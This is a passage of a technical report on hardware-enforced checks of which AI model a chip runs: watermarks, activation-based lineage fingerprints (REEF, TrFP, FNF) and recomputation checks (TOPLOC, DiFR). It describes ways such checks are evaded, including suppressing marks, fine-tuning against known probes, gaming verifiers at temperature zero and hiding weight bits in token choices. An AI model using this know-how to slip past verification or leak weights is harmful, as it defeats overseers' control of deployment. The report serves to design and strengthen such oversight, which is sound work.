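A check for query-based marks is easy to add to a chip's startup routine, because the chip already has to run the model. The check must run on the chip itself, using the weights that will serve customers. If the host software handles the prompts, the operator can send them to a marked model on another machine.

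### Licensed models and banned models

All of these marks need the developer's cooperation before release. That is reasonable under a licence check, because an authority can require a mark in return for approval and chips can refuse any model without one. But a developer whose model is banned, or likely to be, has no reason to add a mark or share its key. The authority can't add one later either, because it can't reach copies people have already downloaded. A chip enforcing a ban would find no mark in such a model or in most lawful models.

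Whoever controls a model may be able to remove or suppress its mark. This could let a banned model run, but it would not help the operator under a licence check, because chips would refuse a model without a detectable mark.

How much alteration a mark should survive also depends on the rule. Order-coded marks and iSeal's trained habits usually survive fine-tuning, which makes them good evidence of a model's origin but poor evidence that it is still the model the authority examined. AttestLLM rejected the model after fine-tuning, as a licence check should. A developer could use both kinds in one model, with a fragile mark or a signed hash for the chip to check and a durable mark for tracing leaked copies.

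A durable mark could help enforce a ban on a model if its developer was once willing to add the mark. Suppose an authority requires marks in all licensed models and later withdraws its approval of one, for example after discovering a dangerous ability. Chips could then check for that model's mark and block the original and any derivatives that still carry it.

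## Tracing a model's descent from its activations

Watermarks need a cooperative developer, and a comparison of weights can fail if someone has rewritten them. An inspector who can run the model can instead compare its activations with those of a known model. Rewriting the weights without changing the outputs usually leaves the residual stream unchanged or alters it in a simple way. Reordering or rescaling the feed-forward neurons, or making matched changes to Q and K or to V and O, doesn't affect it. Reordering or rotating the stream itself changes nearly every activation, but in the same way for every input, so the relations between the activations for different inputs stay the same.

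The small network's hidden activations are (0.52, 0, 0.94) for the input (1, 0) and (0, 0.77, 0.06) for the input (0, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding the products gives 0.0564. If the third neuron moves to the front, the lists become (0.94, 0.52, 0) and (0.06, 0, 0.77), but the sum is still 0.0564. CKA compares two tables of such sums, so reordering the neurons doesn't affect it. With AWM, the inspector first had to recover the order of the stream. CKA doesn't require this because each row of a table belongs to an input, and the inspector already knows which input is which.

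An inspector who uses activations also doesn't need a separate reader for each weight format, because the chip unpacks quantized weights and applies any adapter before it computes.

### What the inspector has to arrange

The inspector needs a fixed set of probe inputs, a way to read the model's activations while it processes them, and the reference model's results for the same probes. *SoK*, a survey of model fingerprinting (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), calls fingerprints taken this way "forward-pass" and those taken from the weights alone "static".

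Running 200 probes of 30 tokens each through the 6.7-billion-weight example model takes about 80 trillion operations, which a data-centre chip can do in less than a second. Reading the activations is harder, because the chip soon overwrites the residual stream. Trusted software on the chip has to copy it at the right moment, and the inspector has to be sure that the probes went to the model that serves customers.

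### REEF

In *REEF*, Zhang and colleagues first trained small classifiers to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of Llama-2-7B. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time on a derivative's activations, but only about half the time on an unrelated model's. A classifier needs activations of a fixed width in a fixed order, however, so the researchers replaced it with CKA:

1. Run both models on 200 samples from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly.
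2. For each sample, record the residual stream at the last token, after block 18. The last token's activations can reflect the whole text.
3. Arrange each model's activations in a table with one row per sample, and compute the ordinary, uncorrected CKA of the two tables.

At block 18, models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.9973 on average, while unrelated models averaged 0.2223. The method also worked after changes that had made weight comparisons fail. Llemma scored 0.996 after further training on 700 billion tokens, and six Sheared-LLaMA models scored at least 0.93.

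Other results in the paper show that high scores don't require descent. FuseLLM-7B scored 0.67 with OpenLLaMA and 0.62 with MPT-7B, although it learned only from their outputs, so both scores would be false positives under a ban based on descent. Zhang and colleagues also report scores of 0.93 to 0.999 between another merged model, FuseChat, and three much larger models. Those three scores are probably a copying error, because they match the scores for three Sheared-LLaMA models to four decimal places.

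The researchers trained a small model from scratch on the same data as an existing model, 1.5-Pints, and reported the results in an appendix. REEF gave the two models a similarity score between 0.76 and 0.79, compared with at least 0.988 for a true derivative and its source. It ranked the pairs correctly, but a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged the independently trained model as a derivative too.

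### Why unrelated models score so high

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust REEF's scores. The first is that ordinary CKA is biased. It gave a score of 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random data, each with 200 samples of 8,192 dimensions. The correction that AWM also uses reduced the score to 0.001.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes an approximation that gives the same figure. With Llama-2-7B's width of 4,096, it would still give 0.95. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), adding random noise to activations also raised uncorrected CKA, even though it made the activations less informative. A noisy chip could therefore make an unrelated model look more like a banned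 one.

The second problem, that separately trained models score as similar, remains after the correction. Tang and colleagues computed corrected CKA for every pair of seven separately trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The scores ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 and averaged 0.69. When the researchers replaced all the weights with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46. Architecture and shared inputs therefore account for part of the similarity, and training adds the rest, probably because models trained on similar text for the same task learn to treat the same inputs as similar to one another.

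A correction can't remove the similarity between unrelated models, because that similarity is real. In a test of 14 models, with a base and a chat version from each family, the average similarity after correction was 0.801 for related pairs and 0.646 for unrelated pairs, but the two groups overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with the separately trained Qwen2.5-7B and 0.674 with its own chat version, so no threshold could classify both pairs correctly.

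REEF's original scores for unrelated models were much lower, perhaps because Zhang and colleagues used Llama-2-7B as the reference. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) also ran REEF and got 0.37 and 0.42 when they compared Llama-2-7B's chat version with two unrelated models. Newer pairs scored higher, such as 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B, and 0.91 for ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B.

#### Ranking candidates instead of using a threshold

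REEF is better at picking the closest match from a list. In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), REEF ranked the correct base model first for all 48 derivatives of six families. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) set a harder test, with 22 models and a list of 19 possible parents that included close relatives. REEF ranked the true parent first in 15 cases and among the top three in 21. But ranking always puts some candidate first, even if the model on the chip descends from none of them, so ranking alone isn't enough for a chip to enforce a ban.

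Before computing CKA, Zeng, Chen and Wu also divided each entry of the stream by its standard deviation across the probes. This stops a few very large entries from dominating the score but makes the score sensitive to rotations of the stream. Anyone writing a specification should therefore state whether to include this step.

Their own method, BReF, doesn't need access to hidden activations. It gives a model 971 multiple-choice questions and repeats each one with 13 small edits, such as an extra space. For each edit, it records how the probabilities of the four answers change. To compare two models, it selects the 25 questions where the edits change both models' probabilities most, then computes the cosine similarity between the two sets of changes. BReF ranked the right parent first in all 22 cases, and in 18 to 20 of them when the researchers changed the order of the answer options. It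 needs 13,594 inputs per model, which took under seven minutes on one graphics card.

### TrFP: measuring how each block changes the stream

Tang and colleagues propose a different measurement, called TrFP. Instead of comparing where the activations are after one block, it compares how much each block moves them. Let h_0 be the residual stream at the last token before the first block, and h_l the stream after l blocks. Writing |v| for the length of a list v, TrFP takes three measurements for each block and probe:

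ρ_l = |h_(l+1) - h_l| / |h_l|

δ_l = ρ_l - ρ_(l-1)

e_l = |h_(l+1) - h_0|

The first is the size of the block's update relative to the stream it received. The second is the difference between that relative size and the previous block's, and is zero for the first block. The third is the stream's distance from its starting point.

Suppose a stream of two entries starts at (3, 4), and two blocks take it to (6, 8) and then (0, 8). The first block adds (3, 4), which has length 5, to a stream of length 5, so ρ is 1. The second adds (-6, 0) to a stream of length 10, so ρ is 0.6 and δ is -0.4. The stream ends at a distance of 5 from its start. Swapping the two entries throughout gives (4, 3), (8, 6) and (8, 0), and every length stays the same.

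The proof for a real model works the same way. Reordering feed-forward neurons, or making a matching reordering inside an attention layer, doesn't change the stream. Reordering the stream itself shuffles h_l and h_(l+1) identically, so their lengths and the length of their difference stay the same. The argument also covers a single rotation of the whole stream, although Tang and colleagues don't discuss that case. It doesn't cover SliceGPT's separate rotation for each block, because h_l and h_(l+1) are then in different coordinates, and their difference is meaningless unless an inspector first undoes the rotations. REEF doesn't have this problem because it works on one block at a time.

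To turn the measurements into a fingerprint, TrFP

1. subtracts the average over all probes from each measurement at each block, which removes patterns common to every input,
2. divides each kind of measurement by its overall spread, so that none of the three dominates,
3. matches the blocks of the two models by relative depth if one model has more blocks than the other, and
4. computes the cosine similarity of the three numbers for each probe at each matched block, and averages the results.

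The final score runs from -1 to 1. For Llama-2-7B, 200 probes produce a 77-kilobyte fingerprint, compared with 3.3 megabytes for REEF. The fingerprints of 1,000 banned models would fit in 77 megabytes.

### The test on 56 models

Tang and colleagues collected eight models from each of seven families, including base, chat, fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled versions. They compared each family's base and chat versions with all the other models, which gave 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs. Every method used a threshold of 0.5.

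| Method | Average score, related pairs | Average score, unrelated pairs | Related pairs caught | Unrelated pairs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS (without quantized models) | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 0% |

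CREF compares activations along directions that represent particular concepts, and AttnDiff compares how a model's attention shifts between two conflicting versions of a prompt. All three CKA-based methods flagged most or all of the unrelated pairs as related. TrFP was the only method that made no errors, but its scores for unrelated pairs averaged 0.248, so its margin is narrower than that of the two weight-based methods.

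The result for AttnDiff is hard to reconcile with the method's own paper, which reports an average of only 0.165 for eight unrelated models. Different models or prompts may explain the gap. The fixed threshold also makes the CKA methods look worse than they might with a threshold suited to their scores. But the overlap in the 14-model test shows that no threshold would remove all of REEF's errors. The 672 unrelated pairs also come from only seven families.

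Removing δ from TrFP caused no errors in this test, but it lowered the average score for quantized models from 0.88 to 0.84. Each measurement used alone missed between 2% and 7% of the related pairs.

### What the scores for altered models show

Tang and colleagues also compared models with altered versions of themselves. All of these pairs are related, so a good method should give them high scores.

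| Change | PCS | ICS | REEF | TrFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 5 million to 700 billion tokens | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0.02 to 1.00 | 0.995 to 1.00 | 0.999 to 1.00 |
| Pruning Llama-2-7B to make Sheared-LLaMA | 0.02 to 0.03 | 0.29 to 0.57 | 0.42 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 1.00 |
| GPTQ quantization of three models | Not possible | 0.01 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.85 | 0.83 to 0.92 |
| Merging three models into EvoLLM-JP | 0.999 | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.89 to 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.81 |
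| Reordering neurons, heads or the stream | 0.04 to 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.997 to 0.998 |

The *REEF* paper reported a PCS score of only 0.025 for WizardMath, almost certainly because the corresponding weights weren't lined up. Tang and colleagues lined them up first and got 0.9996. Even with this step, Code Llama and Llemma scored only 0.53 and 0.51, which confirms that long training had changed their weights substantially.

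TrFP stayed above 0.5 in every test, but its scores don't track how much the weights changed. Llemma, whose weights had changed a lot, scored 0.9995, while EvoLLM-JP, whose weights are nearly identical to those of its three parents, scored about 0.8. All the fine-tuned models in the table come from Llama-2-7B, and the quantized and merged ones come from other models, so the reference model may matter more than the kind of change. One possible explanation is that a few very large entries dominate the residual stream of Llama-2-7B. If its derivatives inherit them, both REEF and TrFP would mostly measure where those entries appear, which would also explain REEF's low scores for unrelated models in the original paper. A specification should therefore require results on several recent families, not just Llama 2.

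REEF's scores also depend on details of the setup. For one Sheared-LLaMA model, Zhang and colleagues reported 0.97, but Tang and colleagues got 0.42 with what they describe as the original settings.

Like other tests of descent, TrFP is unsuitable for a licence check because it gives a model trained on another 700 billion tokens almost the same score as an untouched copy.

### Keeping the probes private

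Zhang and colleagues tried to remove a model's REEF fingerprint by training it with a penalty for similarity to the original model. When they combined the penalty with an ordinary training goal, the similarity measured by REEF didn't fall. When they used the penalty alone, the model ended up repeating the word "and". This is limited evidence that REEF is robust, because the penalty applied to the model's final scores for each token, not to the activations that REEF compares.

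Tang and colleagues tested TrFP more directly by fine-tuning two models for 1,000 steps with a penalty on the TrFP score itself, using 200 texts from TruthfulQA as probes. The score quickly fell towards -1 on those texts but stayed above 0.5 throughout on a private set from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. A stronger penalty mainly made the models less useful. TrFP's resistance therefore depends on keeping the probes secret. Tang and colleagues say that stronger attacks still need study.

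Keeping the probes secret is realistic for a developer who tests a suspicious model in its own laboratory, but much harder on a chip in the operator's building, because whoever controls the host can normally see every input that reaches the chip. The inspector could send the probes encrypted to a protected region or draw new ones for every check. New probes require new reference results, but these take less than a second per model, so an authority could recompute them for 1,000 banned models in a few minutes.

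TrFP's scores fluctuated noticeably with 10 to 20 probes but were stable with 100 to 200. TrFP separated the one related model from six unrelated ones with each of five collections of text, but the scores varied between collections, so the authority should set the threshold using the kind of probes it will use in practice.

### FNF: groups of neurons that activate together

Liu and colleagues borrowed their method from brain imaging, where researchers look for regions that become active together. FNF looks for similar groups among the entries of the residual stream:

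1. It runs each model on ten passages from Wikipedia and records the output of one block at every token.
2. It uses independent component analysis, a standard way of separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of entries that tend to rise and fall together.
3. It averages the activity of each group at each token, which gives a curve for every passage.
4. It compares each of one model's 64 groups with each of the other's, using Spearman correlation, and averages the result over the passages.
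5. It takes the highest of the 4,096 averages as the score.

Spearman correlation compares ranks instead of values. For example, the curves (1, 2, 10) and (3, 4, 5) have a perfect correlation of 1, because both rise at every step. Reordering the stream moves a group's entries to new positions but doesn't change which entries belong together. Reordered models scored at least 0.997.

Llama-2-7B and its chat version scored 0.95. Chat versions of Llama-2-7B pruned by half scored between 0.50 and 0.95, and two separately trained models with the same architecture scored 0.21 and 0.30. Unrelated models rarely score close to zero, probably because the method picks the best of 4,096 comparisons. When Liu and colleagues averaged over groups at fixed positions, the two separately trained models scored almost exactly zero and the derivatives scored between 0.31 and 0.89. That version separates derivatives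 from separately trained models better, but it would fail after a reordering.

FNF gave the chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B a correlation of 0.5752. Liu and colleagues call correlations above 0.5 strong and treat this one as a correct sign of shared lineage. But the models are different generations from the same developer, and in *SELF*, Zhang and colleagues list Qwen1.5-7B among the models unrelated to Qwen2.5-7B. FNF gave almost the same score, 0.5743, to Mistral-7B and a true derivative, Solar-10.7B, whose developers built it from Mistral-7B's weights by adding blocks. If FNF were used to enforce a ban on one Qwen model, it could therefore block other models by the same developer that inherited none of its weights. The score doesn't reliably identify a product line either, since Qwen2.5-7B and the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored only 0.46.

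FNF scored other unrelated pairs lower than CKA did. Qwen2.5-7B and GLM4-9B, for example, scored 0.26 with FNF and 0.86 with CKA.

### When the chip sees only users' inputs

An operator may refuse to let an inspector run probes, or the check may have to work in the background while the chip serves customers. The inspector then has to use whatever inputs users send, and someone has to run each reference model on those inputs after they arrive to get the reference results.

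This removes most of the storage advantage. Instead of a 77-kilobyte fingerprint, the inspector needs the full weights of every reference model, or 13.5 terabytes for 1,000 models the size of the example. It also takes more computation. If the inspector samples 200 requests of 1,000 tokens each, running them through one reference model takes about 2.7 quadrillion operations, or about seven seconds on a chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second. Running them through 1,000 reference models would take nearly two hours. The inspector also has to handle customers' private text, either by copying it to another machine or by running the reference models inside a protected region.

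The scores depend on the input, and users' inputs are less predictable than probes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of REEF, the gap in scores between derived and unrelated models was about 0.8 on TruthfulQA but only 0.5 on ToxiGen. A threshold set on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another, and the text a chip processes may change during the day, for example from computer code to customer complaints. The inspector can compensate by scoring some models known to be unrelated on the same requests. Chat software also often ends every request with the same marker, which may make activations at the last token more alike across requests and so make methods that read that token less reliable.

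FNF depends more on the length of the input text than on its meaning. When comparing Llama-2-7B's chat version with Llemma, it gave a score of 0.87 on Wikipedia passages and 0.74 on random tokens, but 0.44 on film reviews of about ten tokens each. Ordinary requests should therefore work if they are long enough. However, FNF's formula assumes that both models split a text into the same number of tokens, and models with different vocabularies often don't.

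If a model is split across several chips, one chip may hold only part of the activations. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that corrected CKA can be far too low when it uses only a sample of the neurons, even if the full activations match perfectly. A check on such a chip could miss a derivative unless it used the paper's further correction. TrFP has a different problem if each chip holds a few whole blocks, because the later chips never receive h_0, which is needed to compute e.

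The inspector has much less work to do if the operator declares which model the chip is running. They then need only one reference copy and can compare the activations number by number.

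## Checking a declared model by recomputing its activations

When an operator declares which model a chip is running, an inspector doesn't have to search a list of known models. The question is whether the declared model produced the chip's answers, and anyone with a reference copy can test this by running some of the work again. The check uses requests that the chip has already served, so it doesn't need the secret probes that tracing methods rely on. It usually goes as follows:

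1. The operator logs each prompt and answer, along with the declared model and its settings. Some methods also log a random seed or a short fingerprint of the activations.
2. The verifier picks some of the records at random.
3. The verifier feeds each prompt and its answer to the reference copy as one text, and reads off the activations and token scores at every position.
4. The verifier compares these with the log. If they differ by more than a threshold, the declaration is probably false.

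Checking an answer takes less time than generating it. A model has to read nearly all of its weights for every token it generates, but the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all the tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) puts checking at three to five times as many tokens per second as generating. Using the logged answer also keeps small differences from growing, whereas if the verifier generated a new answer, one different word could change all the text after it.

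### Why honest reruns differ

The verifier can't always demand a perfect match, because rounding depends on the order in which chips add numbers. The chip itself is rarely random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on one GPU gives the same bits every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies variation in batch size, the number of requests that the server processes together, as the largest source of differences.

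When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny change can decide which one the model picks. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which the model Qwen3-235B answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), 16 of 20 repeated runs matched the first run token for token.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) ranks the causes of these differences by the size of their effect. The number format matters most, followed by the software for the attention layers and then the type of chip. Batch size and how the operator splits the model across chips have smaller effects. Two cards of the same type gave identical results, but switching between two versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's hidden activations by 1% to 5%. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of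 Large Language Models* (2026) uses such differences to identify the hardware and software behind a service.

### TOPLOC: comparing the largest activations

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a fingerprint that tolerates this noise because it uses only the largest activations. Small activations are unreliable because they often come from large numbers that nearly cancel, so a slight rounding difference can change them completely. The researchers compared exponents, the bits that set a number's scale, in 2,000 answers from Llama 3.1 8B. They found 16,071 exponent errors of 100 or more, all but six of them in the smaller half of the activations.

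The operator computes the fingerprint once every 32 new tokens:

1. The software takes the activations of the last hidden layer and finds the 128 entries furthest from zero.
2. It treats the 16 bits of each value as a whole number, and finds the polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value.
3. It stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients.

The verifier recomputes the activations, finds the 128 largest entries and evaluates the stored polynomial at their positions. Suppose the operator keeps only two entries, with the value 7 at position 2 and 13 at position 5. The line through these points is 3 + 2x, so the operator stores the coefficients 3 and 2. If the verifier's largest entries are also at positions 2 and 5, the line returns 7 and 13. A different model might have its largest entries at positions 1 and 4, where the line returns 5 and 11, which are unrelated to that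 model's values.

The real scheme uses remainders after division by a chosen number, and storing that number takes two more bytes. A fingerprint therefore needs 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Storing the positions and values directly would take 768 bytes, and storing all the final activations for those tokens would take 262 kilobytes.

The verifier first compares the exponents of each pair of values. Where they agree, it compares the fraction bits, also called the mantissa. For example, BF16 stores 0.52 as 0.51953125. The next value up, 0.5234375, has the same exponent and a fraction one step larger. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, if the mean difference between fractions is more than 10 steps, or if the median difference is more than eight.

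| Difference between the operator's run and the verifier's | Exponents that differed, out of 128 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Type or number of chips, or attention software | At most 28 | Accepted |
| A hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 | Rejected |
| A hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 | Rejected |
| A different model | At least 125 | Rejected |

The method also detected BF16 arithmetic when the operator had promised FP32. The exponents sometimes all matched, but the fractions differed by far too much. FP8 was harder to tell from BF16, and Ong and colleagues say telling them apart may be reliable only if both sides use the same type of chip and the same attention software.

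The method made no errors in these experiments, but the researchers chose the thresholds after examining results from some of the same tests. The four models were also easy to tell apart. A lightly fine-tuned copy of the declared model is harder to distinguish from the original, and Ong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss one.

A matching fingerprint shows that the declared model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. Some operators speed up their service with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one checks them. TOPLOC can't detect whether the large model actually checked the draft.

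### DiFR: checking the tokens themselves

Token-DiFR, the first of the two DiFR methods, tests whether the declared model would have chosen the same words, and it needs no stored fingerprint. Language models choose words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, or seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can repeat the random choices.

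In the sampling method that Karvonen and colleagues studied, the software adds noise to every token's score and picks the highest total:

total_i = score_i + T × noise_i

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. With a temperature of 1 and a vocabulary of three words, the verifier might compute:

| Token | Score | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
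| blue | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| green | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The verifier expects "blue". If the log contains "blue", the token scores 0. If it contains "red", the score is the gap between the totals for "blue" and "red", 0.1, which rounding might explain. "Green" would score 1.4, which is much harder to explain by rounding. The verifier caps extreme scores and then averages the scores over many tokens.

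The check needs many tokens because even an altered model usually picks the expected token. Honest runs with the standard serving software, vLLM, matched the verifier's choice for at least 97% of tokens. Storing the weights in four bits lowered the match rate only to 92% or 93%.

A subtler change is to store the cache of earlier tokens' keys and values in 8 bits instead of 16. The weights stay the same, and 96% to 97% of tokens still matched.

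The seed makes the test harder to fool. An older method measures only how unlikely the text is under the reference model. On a quantized model whose temperature had been adjusted to hide the difference, that method did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

### DiFR: compressing the activations

The second method, Activation-DiFR, provides evidence from every token, even when the operator and the verifier chose the same one. Both use a shared seed to generate the same few random directions. Each projects its final activations onto these directions, which reduces thousands of numbers to perhaps 8 or 32. The verifier then measures the distance between the two short lists. Random projection approximately preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually produce lists that are far apart.

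The small network's hidden activations for the input (1, 0) are (0.52, 0, 0.94), and their dot product with the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) is 1.064. Storing the weights in BF16 changes the dot product by about 0.0008, while rounding the weights to multiples of 0.25 changes it by 0.036, more than 40 times as much.

Karvonen and colleagues report detection as AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a batch of tokens from an altered model scores higher than an honest batch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, with honest runs on two types of GPU.

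| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in four bits | 300 tokens, AUC 0.9993 | 2 tokens, AUC 0.9997 |
| Cache in eight bits | 3,000 tokens, AUC 0.9976 | 8 tokens, AUC 0.9982 |

Near-perfect detection took more tokens when the false positive rate was capped at 1%. Token-DiFR then needed 1,000 tokens for the four-bit weights and 10,000 for the eight-bit cache, while Activation-DiFR needed four for the weights and 16 for the cache.

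Activation-DiFR also needs less storage than TOPLOC. In the hardest setting, the operator used A100 GPUs and the verifier used newer H200s. To detect the eight-bit cache with an AUC of 0.999, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. When both sides used H200s, Activation-DiFR needed 0.28 bytes and TOPLOC needed 0.56. All four figures assume one byte per stored number and would double with two bytes, as in TOPLOC's original design.

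#### What counts as an honest run

The results depend on which set-ups the verifier accepts as honest. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with the Hugging Face library instead of vLLM, the average token score was 0.06. The four-bit version averaged 0.05, leaving out tokens that the verifier's settings ruled out entirely. The researchers excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main results for this model because they considered the differences too large to treat as noise. That is reasonable, but a specification would have to name the permitted software in advance, or an honest operator could fail the check.

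Averaging can also hide rare faults. The researchers simulated a bug that, for 1% of tokens, picked one of the top two candidates at random, regardless of their scores. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average detection score didn't reveal the bug, but counting only the most extreme detection scores did, with 10,000 tokens.

In November 2025, the team tested five public services running Llama 3.1 8B. They set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness and the need for a seed. Groq's results were close to those of an unquantized model, and Silicon Flow's matched the FP8 version it advertised. The other three differed more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older conversation format with an older built-in instruction. That probably explains much of the difference, so a mismatch can occur even when the weights are correct.

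A dishonest service could also run the declared model only at temperature zero, so verifiers need to test ordinary traffic too, which requires the operator to share its seeds and sampling method.

### Variation that remains when the seed is fixed

An insider who controlled a server could leak a model's weights by encoding them in the model's choice of words. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) found that even with the seed fixed, rounding could change which token is chosen about 2% of the time. If each of these tokens has two candidates, it can carry one bit, so a 500-token answer with ten of them could hide about ten bits.

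Rinberg and colleagues also found variation that their noise model doesn't explain. In tests on a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens got the most suspicious score possible. If such tokens occur independently, about 39% of honest 500-token answers contain at least one. A verifier therefore shouldn't accuse an operator based on a single token.

The researchers reduced the problem by also checking each token's rank before the noise is added. Most correctly chosen tokens were among the model's top 16, so a suspicious token with a much lower rank deserves more attention. They left open how to combine scores across tokens, because that depends on whether an attacker concentrates changes in one user's answers or spreads them over many.

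### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya's approach removes the variation instead of modelling it. Repeated runs matched in every bit when both used the same

- type of chip,
- weights, in the same number format,
- division of the model across chips,
- software versions, and
- batch size at each step.

Only the batch size changes constantly during normal service, and recording it takes one number per step. The exceptions were some models with integer-quantized weights, whose software let parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. A different kernel solved the problem for one of these models.

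The verifier can recompute the activations on a different type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary CPU. In tests on single layers of Qwen3-4B, it reproduced every activation exactly, including 71 million values in an attention layer. The program doesn't yet cover chips from other manufacturers or mixture-of-experts models, which include most leading models.

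With exact arithmetic, the operator can log a cryptographic hash of one activation list from the end of the computation. The verifier recomputes the list and compares hashes, so it doesn't need to choose a threshold.

Operators can also use kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the serving programs vLLM and SGLang have adopted this approach. An early version reduced throughput by about 20%, although DeepSeek reports little loss with its own kernels. *LLM-42* proposes generating all text in the usual way, then checking the output only for requests that need repeatable answers and redoing any tokens that rounding changed.

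### How much work to recompute

A verifier can check a small random sample, provided the operator can't predict which records it will contain. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 - (1 - p)^k

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records the operator has. At 6,000 tokens per record, these checks would take about 11 minutes for the 6.7-billion-weight example model on a chip that performs 400 trillion operations per second.

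Imitating a GPU on CPUs takes much longer. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, Cankaya's figures imply that checking 3,200 records of that length would keep about 30 CPUs running all day. Checking ten times as many records, each with 100,000 tokens, would need about 2,750 CPUs.

The formula assumes that checking one false record is enough to expose it. This is realistic for bit-exact checks and often for activation fingerprints, but Token-DiFR may need 10,000 tokens, or about 17 answers of 600 tokens, to detect an eight-bit cache. If an operator used the eight-bit cache for only a few requests, averaging over a random sample would dilute the evidence.

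### When the verifier lacks the weights or the operator's help

All these methods require the declared model's weights, which a company may refuse to share. *IMMACULATE* (2026) runs the reference computation in FP32 inside a protected region of a CPU. Since hardware can attest to such a region, an inspector might accept the result without having the weights.

Cryptographic proofs let a verifier check a computation without the weights, but they are slow to produce. In one large test in *Seal, Then Sample*, the proof took 13.9 hours to produce for each run of the model and 46 seconds to verify. It covered five of the 163 pieces of the computation, so if one piece were false, a random choice of five would include it about 3% of the time.

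Methods such as TOPLOC also need the operator's cooperation, as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) points out, but a customer can run an output-only test on the returned text. With 200 requests, TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) kept false alarms to 6.9% or less on 26 honest services, and in 13 of 16 settings it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a cheaper model had answered 10% of the requests.

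### Failed checks and permitted variants

A failed check can refute a declaration but does little to identify the real model. In the TOPLOC tests, nearly all the exponents differed whether the other model was a larger Llama or came from another developer. To identify the model, the verifier would have to repeat the check with other reference copies or use a method for tracing which model it was derived from.

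If an authority permits a four-bit version of a model, the verifier needs a reference copy with exactly those four-bit weights. If the verifier used the BF16 original instead, an honest operator's activations could fail the check within a few tokens. Loosening the threshold enough to accept them would also let through other changes of similar size. The verifier therefore needs a full copy of the weights for each permitted version, while a hash-based check needs only 32 bytes per version.

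TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR would reject an honest operator who rotated the model's residual stream, as QuaRot does, unless the verifier applied the same rotation to the reference copy. Token-DiFR is less affected because the rotation leaves the token scores unchanged apart from rounding.

### Work missing from the log

Recomputation covers only the work the operator submits, so the verifier needs separate evidence that the log is complete, such as data captured by network taps or an account of the chips' total computing time.

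Bit-exact checks can sometimes reveal unlogged requests, because processing one alongside the logged requests changes the batch size, which may alter the logged results. However, Cankaya found that neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results. With prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect the results while the chip was processing the prompt. Kernels whose results don't depend on batch size would remove this evidence, so an authority that wanted to rely on it would have to forbid them, even though they make honest reruns easier to match.

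## Choosing a threshold and counting the errors

A chip that enforces a ban has to decide from a similarity score whether to run a model, usually by refusing any model that scores above a threshold. Tang and colleagues set their threshold at 0.5 because earlier papers had used that value. This makes their results easy to compare but doesn't account for how much harm each kind of error does.

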